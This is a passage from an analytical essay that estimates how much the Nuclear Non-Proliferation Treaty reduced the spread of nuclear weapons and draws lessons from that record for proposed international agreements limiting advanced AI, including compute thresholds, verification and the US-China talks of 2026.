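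It is harder to show that Iran's membership brought on the attacks. Israel can't have planned a campaign of that size in the one day between the board's finding and the attack, though the finding may have made the attack easier to justify. An Iran outside the treaty, enriching uranium with no inspectors, would have alarmed Israel at least as much. Inspectors published where Iran's declared plants were and how much uranium they held, but Western spies had found the buried plant at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. India, Pakistan and Israel avoided such attacks because they had powerful friends or finished their bombs in time, and staying out of the treaty would not have given Iran either advantage.

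Leaving the treaty now would end the IAEA's right to inspect, because Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership, but it would not cancel the Council's sanctions. It could also lose Iran some goodwill in Moscow, since Komsomolskaya Pravda reports that the Kremlin has said it has no interest in an Iranian withdrawal. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, told reporters that Iran would not leave, on instructions from higher officials. Vetogate (2026), an Egyptian news site, quotes him as saying that a country should withdraw only once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal in parliament could do further harm. If other officials think as he does, the consequences of leaving are keeping Iran in the treaty for now, but they would not keep it from building a bomb while still a member.

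## How many states would have the bomb without the treaty

Nine states have nuclear weapons. If the NPT held others back, there would be more without it. Estimates of how many more usually start from what American officials expected in the early 1960s, before the treaty existed.

### What officials expected

President Kennedy made the best-known forecast on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a ban on nuclear tests. He said he feared that "unless we are successful" the number of nuclear powers would grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons" (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy 1963). There were six nuclear-armed states in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, counting India as well.

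According to Lavoy's *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Kennedy drew on a secret memo that his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him five weeks earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He expected many others to follow as the cost fell. Four of the eight eventually built one, China and Israel by 1973 and India and South Africa later.

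American intelligence agencies were less alarmed. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), finished that June, also named eight countries with the means to build a bomb within ten years. Lavoy assumed the two lists were the same, but the names the CIA has since released include Canada and Italy rather than Australia and South Africa. The agencies believed that only China had started a weapons program. They expected Israel to try unless outside pressure deterred it, were unsure about Sweden, and considered a bomb unlikely in the other five. They correctly predicted that there would be no "widespread proliferation" over the next ten years.

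Other estimates were less accurate. The table draws on a National Security Archive guide (2005), Lavoy, the declassified *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) and, for 1975, an article by Carl Robichaud in the magazine Asterisk.

| Date | What American intelligence expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Up to ten countries could make a bomb; even odds that Japan would | France, China and Israel had one by 1967; Japan never did |
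| 1961 | France and possibly Israel had decided to build one; Sweden and India might | France and Israel did, India tested in 1974, Sweden never did |
| October 1964 | Better than even odds that India would decide to build one within a few years | India tested a device in 1974 |
| December 1964 | Israel had probably decided against a bomb | Israel had one by about 1967 |
| 1966 | India would probably start a program soon; Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the likeliest to want a bomb within ten years | All but Egypt built one |
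| 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentive | Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built one |

### Why the treaty can't take credit for every wrong forecast

In *A Nuclear Nightmare Averted*, published in The Atlantic in 2015, the political scientist Graham Allison compared Kennedy's prediction of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states with today's nine. He credited alliances, military threats and wars as well as the treaty. The gap between Kennedy's figures and today's total is 6 to 16 states, but attributing all of it to the treaty would ignore the other reasons his prediction was wrong.

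Kennedy was partly giving a warning. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) notes that he was arguing for a test ban, and that "unless we are successful" referred to the negotiations over it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial test ban that August, nearly seven years before the NPT took effect. The CIA had expected a test ban to deter states from seeking the bomb, so part of the difference may be due to the test ban rather than the NPT.

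Many people at the time also assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Robichaud quotes Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, who wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" once it had the physical ability. Kennedy's highest figures make most sense on that assumption. But his officials also considered what governments wanted. A table in McNamara's memo rated each country's motivation as high for China, moderate for West Germany, and very low for Japan unless China's behavior changed that. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, likewise argued in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (Rostow 1964) that Washington should study each government's political and military considerations.

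The result also depends on the choice of forecast. The CIA's estimate of June 1963 assumed no treaty, because the Soviet Union was refusing any terms acceptable to the West. Its forecast for the next ten years was still fairly accurate, so comparing it with the outcome would show no effect from the treaty. That isn't a fair test either, since the treaty was in force for only the last three of those years.

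The 1975 list is more telling, because its compilers knew about the treaty. They named ten countries, and only three more states have built a bomb since. The treaty's existence can't explain why the other seven didn't, because the forecasters had already allowed for it, though stronger inspections and export controls may explain some of them. In their own explanation in 1985, American intelligence officials quoted by Lavoy concluded that incentives to build a bomb "have not been as strong as once thought" and that the costs had also risen.

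### How few estimates there are

Apparently nobody has published an estimate of how many nuclear-armed states there would be without the NPT, using a method that others could check. These are the nearest substitutes:

| Source | Conclusion | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s | A warning about the failure of test ban talks |
| The Atlantic | Nine, where Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 | Comparison with his forecast |
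| CIA | No number; a treaty would stop its members and inhibit some others | Judgments about individual countries |
| CSIS | Perhaps more proliferation without the treaty, or at least proliferation that was easier to do and harder to stop | Argument from what inspections revealed |
| Coe and Vaynman | Substantially more proliferation without the wider regime | A model of superpower bargaining and data on enforcement |
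| Fuhrmann and Lupu | No count; a lower yearly chance of pursuit for members | Matched statistical comparison |
| Skeptics such as Betts | About the same number | Argument that members had already decided |

Five years before the treaty opened for signature, the CIA's analysts expected China to refuse to sign and doubted that France or Israel would sign. China and France stayed out until 1992, and Israel never joined. The analysts thought a treaty would still discourage other states outside it and strengthen opponents of the bomb within those states. They were too confident that it would stop every state that joined, since North Korea joined and later built the bomb.

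American officials also tried to find out who would join a treaty. In July 1965, *Attitudes of Selected Countries on Accession to a US-Soviet Co-sponsored Draft Agreement*, by the State Department's intelligence chief, Thomas Hughes, assessed how receptive the likely candidates would be. But a government's willingness to sign a treaty does not establish what it would do without one.

Many writers credit the treaty without estimating how many states would have the bomb if it didn't exist. For example, Jennifer Knox and Sharon Squassoni write in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021) that most observers think the treaty played "the pivotal role" in halting the bomb's spread.

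### A rough count

Fuhrmann and Lupu's statistical estimates allow a rough count. For a state at high risk of seeking the bomb, they put the yearly chance of pursuit at 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. Suppose that there are 15 such states, that each percentage is the chance of starting a program in a given year, and that these chances stay the same for 30 years.

Outside the treaty, a state has a 93.35 percent chance of not starting a nuclear program in any one year. Its chance of never starting one in 30 years is 0.9335³⁰, or about 13 percent, so it has an 87 percent chance of starting one in that time. Of 15 such states, about 13 would start programs. If the same 15 states were inside the treaty, each would have a 1 − 0.9886³⁰, or about 29 percent, chance of starting one, and about four would do so.

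Membership therefore prevented about nine programs, but not all of them would have produced a bomb. In Hymans's count, three of the ten projects that began in or after 1970 succeeded. If 30 percent of the prevented programs had succeeded, there would be two or three more nuclear-armed states (2.6) without the treaty, for a total of 11 or 12 instead of nine.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

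| Assumption changed | Programs outside | Programs inside | Nuclear-armed states prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 high-risk states | 8.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 25 high-risk states | 21.8 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| 10 years | 7.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 years | 14.5 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Weaker treaty effect, from Jo and Gartzke's dates | 13.1 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| 15 percent of programs succeed | 13.1 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
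| 59 percent succeed, as in Hymans's full list since 1945 | 13.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Two-thirds succeed outside, one-seventh inside | 13.1 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Yearly figures include programs already under way | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Extending the period from 30 to 50 years slightly lowers the result, because by then nearly every state outside the treaty has already started a program, while members are still starting them.

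Among Hymans's ten later projects, two-thirds of those by non-members succeeded, compared with one-seventh of those by members. These rates give the highest figure in the table, but they rest on very few cases.

The last row corrects a flaw in the count, because Fuhrmann and Lupu's yearly chances include the later years of programs already under way. If a typical program lasts ten years, their figures imply that a high-risk state has about a 0.7 percent chance per year of starting one outside the treaty and about 0.1 percent inside. The treaty would then have reduced the number of nuclear-armed states by less than one. But this correction may be too large, since it predicts half a program among 15 members, while by Jo and Gartzke's dates members started or restarted five between 1970 and 2000.

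Changing several assumptions together widens the range. With 10 states, the weaker treaty effect and a 15 percent success rate, the treaty prevents about 0.5 nuclear-armed states. With 25 states and a 59 percent success rate, it prevents between eight and nine. If the whole difference between members and non-members is a selection effect, it prevents none.

### Chain reactions and superpower pressure

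The count treats each state's decision as independent, but one country's bomb can lead its neighbors to want one. In 1965 Gilpatric's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation warned that an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably set off a chain reaction in Pakistan, Israel and Egypt. The intelligence agencies discussed a similar "Snowball Effect" the next year. If the treaty kept one country from building a bomb, it may also have kept others from following.

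American officials in the 1960s thought that China's bomb might lead India and Japan to build their own, that an Indian bomb might lead Pakistan to build one and an Israeli bomb might lead Egypt to, and that Sweden might build one if the bomb spread widely. State Department analysts foresaw in 1965 that Pakistan would ask China for help. Of these five countries, only India and Pakistan built bombs, although India's reasons went beyond fear of China.

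If two in five is a fair guide, each new nuclear-armed state leads on average to 0.4 more, each of those leads to another 0.4, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times the original number, which raises the estimate from 2.6 to 4.4. Five cases is a very small sample, and the treaty may have helped to restrain Japan and Egypt, so the rate without it might have been higher than 0.4.

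Accounting for superpower pressure would lower the figure, since the United States and the Soviet Union could have continued to restrain their allies without a treaty. If that pressure would have prevented half of the bombs credited to the treaty, 2.6 falls to 1.3. Applying both adjustments gives 2.2, close to the original 2.6.

Without the treaty, the superpowers might not have kept up the pressure. In Coe and Vaynman's model, they enforce restraint only if most other states give up the bomb voluntarily, and the treaty may have encouraged those states to do so. In 1963 American intelligence agencies thought that Moscow wanted to prevent the bomb's spread, but not enough to make major changes in its policy. In 1966 they warned that both superpowers might be unwilling to put nonproliferation ahead of their other aims.

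The treaty may also have restrained states outside it, such as Brazil, whose risk might have been higher without it. Raising the yearly chance that a state outside the treaty starts a program from 6.65 to 10 percent increases the result only from 2.6 to 3.0, because most of the 15 states would start one anyway. Adding countries would matter more. If ten states that were safe under the treaty became high-risk without it, the treaty would have kept about five states from getting nuclear weapons.

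Assuming a constant risk has the opposite effect. Few governments remain tempted for 30 years, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all lost interest in the bomb within about 20 years of starting a program. If the risk falls over time for reasons unrelated to the treaty, the count of programs the treaty prevented includes some that would never have begun anyway.

### Fifteen real candidates

So far the 15 states have been hypothetical. Allison names 13 that, in his view, started toward a bomb and turned back: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Iraq, Italy, Libya, Romania, South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. Adding West Germany and Japan, which were on McNamara's list, makes 15. Iran, Syria and Switzerland would also be reasonable candidates.

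The rival explanations account for most of these states without the treaty. The table gives the one that seems to fit each country best.

| Main explanation | Countries |
|---|---|
| Leaders had little wish for a bomb, or a new government dropped the idea | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Italy, Japan, Romania, Sweden |
| American protection and pressure | South Korea, Taiwan, West Germany |
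| The bomb was too hard to build | Egypt, Libya, Yugoslavia |
| Defeat in war | Iraq |

Some countries could go in more than one row, since Japan and Italy also had American protection and Egypt also worried about the cost. Canada is the easiest case. By 1963 it had plenty of uranium and three reactors producing plutonium, and the CIA thought Canada could detonate a device within one or two years of deciding to. But every Canadian political party opposed a national bomb. The norm against nuclear weapons doesn't seem to be the main explanation for any of the 15, though it probably helped in Sweden and later in Egypt.

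The treaty may have stopped some of the countries in this table from building a bomb, because a plausible explanation for a country's restraint doesn't mean that restraint was certain. Suppose each of the 15 had a 90 percent chance of staying unarmed without the treaty. We should then expect one or two (1.5 on average) to have built a bomb, and the chance that all 15 would have stayed unarmed is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent. If each had an 80 percent chance, we should expect three to have built one, and the chance that all 15 would have stayed unarmed falls to about 4 percent.

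The treaty most likely made a difference in countries where a later government could have reconsidered building a bomb, such as Australia after 1975, Japan in the 1990s and Egypt, which has bordered a nuclear-armed Israel for decades. The case that it stopped Libya or Yugoslavia is weaker, because both tried to build a bomb and made little progress.

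## What the evidence implies for international agreements on AI

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence borrow from the NPT, often on the assumption that it worked. How much such agreements could achieve depends on why nuclear weapons spread so slowly. If the treaty mainly recorded decisions that governments had already made, copying it would do little.

### Who uses the treaty as a model

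*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the NPT's relative success with the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. In their view, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb's spread. Hatz reports no test of how much of the NPT's success the treaty itself caused, though she notes other scholars' warnings that history offers no direct counterfactual.

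She also describes "NPT+", a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues to limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits. This might require less intrusive monitoring than a strict ban. The NPT's history gives the proposal some support, since Italy ratified the treaty to get uranium and loans, and Egypt to get reactors. But neither was building a bomb at the time, so the benefits persuaded them to ratify without clearly changing their weapons plans.

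*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter agreement. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for training runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would require some developers to use less computation than they already have.

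The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the banned level. But a government that left the agreement with 10,000 such chips could pass the banned level in about 28 hours. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties won't trust one another, so much of the plan deals with verification. They concede that the political will for the plan does not exist yet.

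Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how such an agreement should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and that none of them can physically stop another's AI development, so the main reason to comply is reputation. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. A member could leave on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built leading data center so far took to construct. This would let members respond if an outsider started building one.

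Finke thinks governments accepted the NPT's inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and he assumes that signatories to an AI agreement would see AI the same way. The ratification histories suggest that governments also had practical motives. West Germany, Italy and Japan argued about inspections for years, and Italy and Japan accepted them partly to protect their fuel supplies. An AI agreement might therefore depend less on fear of AI than Finke assumes, provided that countries had something to lose by staying out.

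### The case against the comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others can't get without them. Bomb material fits that description. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, whose production depends heavily on one Taiwanese manufacturer and one Dutch machinery supplier. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips.

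They also point out that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. A country either has a bomb or doesn't, while AI becomes gradually more valuable. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that is already widespread.

The argument about inputs is a good objection to relying on export controls, but a weaker one to agreements in general. About twenty countries learned to make bomb material and never built a bomb, so scarcity of material can't explain their restraint. They seem to have lacked a strong enough reason to build one. Restraint looks harder to achieve with AI, because a state could give up the bomb and keep nuclear power and medicine, while a state that gave up advanced AI might lose something in nearly every industry. The breadth of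 AI's uses is therefore a more serious problem for agreements than the difficulty of controlling its inputs.

### What each explanation of nuclear restraint predicts

If the NPT mostly attracted states that would have forgone nuclear weapons anyway, an AI agreement would likewise attract governments with nothing to give up. Suppose 150 states ban very large training runs, and none of them has a company that could attempt one. All would comply, but the ban would have changed nothing. Membership in existing AI groupings can also mean little. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counts 26 signatories of Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative on supply chains, and 37 members of a rival Chinese organization, with Kazakhstan in both.

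If the treaty constrained its members through inspections, an AI agreement depends on verification. In the model used earlier, a government cheats when (1 − *p*)V > *p*C, so inspectors can deter it only if the chance of catching it in time, *p*, is at least V / (V + C). If the loss from discovery, C, is 20 and the value of a bomb, V, is 10, *p* must be at least 33 percent. If a lead in AI were worth 100, *p* would have to be at least 83 percent.

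Inspectors would also have less time to find a secret AI project than a secret bomb program. Over a 17-year bomb program, a 10 percent chance of discovery each year adds up to 83 percent. If a secret AI project took six months, inspectors would need a 26 percent chance of finding it each month to do as well.

If superpower pressure was the main cause of nuclear restraint, an AI agreement has to start with a bargain between Washington and Beijing, and that bargain has to hold even though each side is tempted to race ahead. Suppose each gets 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A country that races alone for a year gets 5 points, a gain of 2. The other can cancel that gain by racing for one year, which cuts the first country's score from 3 to 1. If racing alone brought 21 points, the gain would be 18, and canceling it would take nine years. A permanent lead would make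 retaliation useless. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give a country such a lead, though they consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept.

If countries went without the bomb because it was too hard to build, then controls on chips matter most for an AI agreement. The nuclear record suggests that controls on technology delay a capable country more often than they stop it. Hymans also found that political interference slowed many bomb programs, and private companies run by engineers should face less of it. Chips might still be a better target for controls than centrifuges, because no single country has the supply chain to make the most advanced ones, while Kemp thought nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge.

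If nuclear restraint came from a norm that made the bomb less attractive, similar restraint on AI would require leaders to stop seeing it as a mark of national greatness. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That sounds more like France in the 1950s than Ukraine in the 1990s. But tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

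### How the conditions differ

The NPT's record is a good guide to AI only where the conditions are similar.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons under the NPT | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| States able to do it | About 30 have had plants able to make bomb material | The United States and China lead; others are further behind |
| Who does the work | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Visibility | Special materials and large plants | Large data centers, but also software and research |
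| Speed | 5 to 29 years for the programs since 1970 that produced a bomb | Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones |
| Gain from defecting | Mainly security and status, most of it from the first bomb | Economic and military, growing with each improvement |
| Limits on the leading states | None on having the bomb | Needed if the aim is to slow development |

An agreement is easier to reach while few states lead in AI, since two governments can bargain more easily than thirty. But the group won't stay small by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. An agreement between the two would therefore have to bring in others within that time.

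Private developers make it harder for a government to keep its promise, because it has to police companies that may have more money than its regulators and know more about the technology. But companies could also support an agreement. Finke notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Their position resembles that of the governments in the 1962 UN survey that would give up the bomb only if their neighbors did. A rule that binds all companies could help one that wants to slow down but fears its competitors. Companies rarely had this reason to support the NPT.

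Researchers disagree about whether inspectors could verify an AI agreement. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who thinks verification could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early. She also cites Sastry and colleagues, who point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can also be copied by anyone once its developer has released it.

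A limit on computation would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same computation. For this reason, the draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts some research, which the NPT does not do. They would enforce these restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Taiwan's nuclear weapons program ended after an informant fled with the evidence in 1988, so whistleblowers can help, but inspectors can't count on having one.

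The NPT also took a long time to negotiate and strengthen. It opened for signature seven years after the Irish resolution of 1961, and the IAEA got its stronger inspection powers only in 1997, six years after the discovery of Iraq's program. At that pace, AI negotiators would be writing rules for models that had been obsolete for years.

The biggest difference between the NPT and an agreement to slow AI down is that the NPT let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons, while a slowdown would require the United States and China to limit their own AI development. The NPT's success or failure is almost no evidence of whether they would agree to that. An agreement that only kept advanced AI from spreading would be closer to the NPT, because it could let the leading states keep what they have, and they would have strong reason to enforce it.

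Treaties that did limit the leading powers are a closer match for AI agreements, and Finke surveys several. Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty by giving notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept the United States and the Soviet Union from building large missile defenses and lasted thirty years, until President George W. Bush decided it no longer served American security. Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, before the treaty expired. Such agreements can last for decades, but only while each leading state thinks it is better off in them.

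### What treaties in general achieve

The evidence on treaties in general is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make those other treaties more effective.

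This finding has the same weakness as the statistics on the NPT, because governments choose which treaties to join and how much enforcement to accept. Governments that already intend to comply have less reason to fear penalties, so treaties with enforcement might do better partly because they attract more willing members. Governments may also save treaties for hard problems, which would make treaties look less effective than they are. Still, an agreement that limits AI for safety reasons and has no penalties would belong to the group of treaties with the poorest record.

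The NPT's enforcement wouldn't work on the states that matter most for AI, because the United States and China can each veto UN sanctions on themselves. Other countries could impose their own penalties, but few could manage if they cut themselves off from either. Finke mentions a technical alternative in which members jointly hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. That would make punishment quick, but it would also let each country shut down part of its rivals' economies, and governments that resisted nuclear inspectors would probably resist this much more.

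The success of trade treaties suggests a more promising design, in which only members that accept inspections get chips and access to foreign data centers. Canada's refusal to sell reactors and uranium to countries outside the NPT helped persuade Italy to ratify the treaty. But Washington restricts chip sales to China to keep its lead, so it can't easily offer them as a reward for accepting inspections. Chips may also be losing their value as a reward. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy, because it is developing its own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

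### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, no binding agreement limits the development of advanced AI. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September. They then agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

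Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These measures are useful but don't limit anyone's AI development. The governments don't appear to have published results from a separate session.

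Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced they would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two had also agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

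The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control". The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and that President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the new understanding. The United States had also tightened its controls on chips days before the summit.

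Britain wants something broader. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, citing Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham hopes the G20 will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit.

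IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. None of them limits how powerful a model can be. Burnham would need American and Chinese consent, and his government expects to begin with private talks, according to the Greek site enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report. Ireland played a similar part in 1961, but a treaty came only when the superpowers wanted one.

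Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia (2026).

### Early signs of screening or constraint

Scholars still argue about the NPT's effect partly because nobody recorded which governments wanted a bomb before they signed. Governments that plan to negotiate on AI could avoid this problem by having companies report their planned training runs, chip orders and data centers, but the reporting would have to start before the negotiations do. Otherwise scholars could end up arguing, as they did over the IMF treaty, about whether changes made before signing were part of the agreement's effect.

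| Evidence | If the agreement only screens | If it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Plans recorded before talks began | Members' plans were already within the limit | Some members drop plans that would have exceeded it |
| Size of training runs | No unusual number just below the limit | Many just below it and few just above |
| Arguments over ratification | Nobody thinks the country is giving anything up | Companies or officials fight to keep something |
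| A rival's breakthrough or a new government | Members that now want to exceed the limit do so | Some stay within it although they now have a reason not to |

The size of training runs may be the most useful of these, since it doesn't depend on anyone's claims about their plans. Without a limit, runs slightly above 10²⁴ operations should be about as common as runs slightly below. If inspectors counted twenty just below and two just above, chance would be a very poor explanation. But the companies might be responding to a domestic law that would have existed without the agreement, so researchers would also need to compare them with similarly resourced companies in countries outside it. A company could also improve its algorithms enough to obey the limit without building weaker AI.

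Orders for chips and electricity are better evidence of what a company intended than its announced plans, because orders cost money and are harder to fake. A company that expects a limit might announce an enormous training run that it never meant to carry out, so that canceling it looks like a sacrifice.

With only two states leading in AI, researchers could never compare members of an agreement with non-members the way Fuhrmann and Lupu did for the NPT. Studying companies would give them more cases, but companies under the same government don't act independently. Researchers would probably learn more from records of the two governments' internal decisions, as they did from Australia's cabinet records, although such records can take decades to become public.

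The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is a small early test of whether such agreements cause restraint. If neither military was planning to let software launch a major attack by itself, keeping the promise won't show that the understanding changed anything. It would be stronger evidence if one of them canceled a weapon it had been developing or added a human decision that slowed its forces down.
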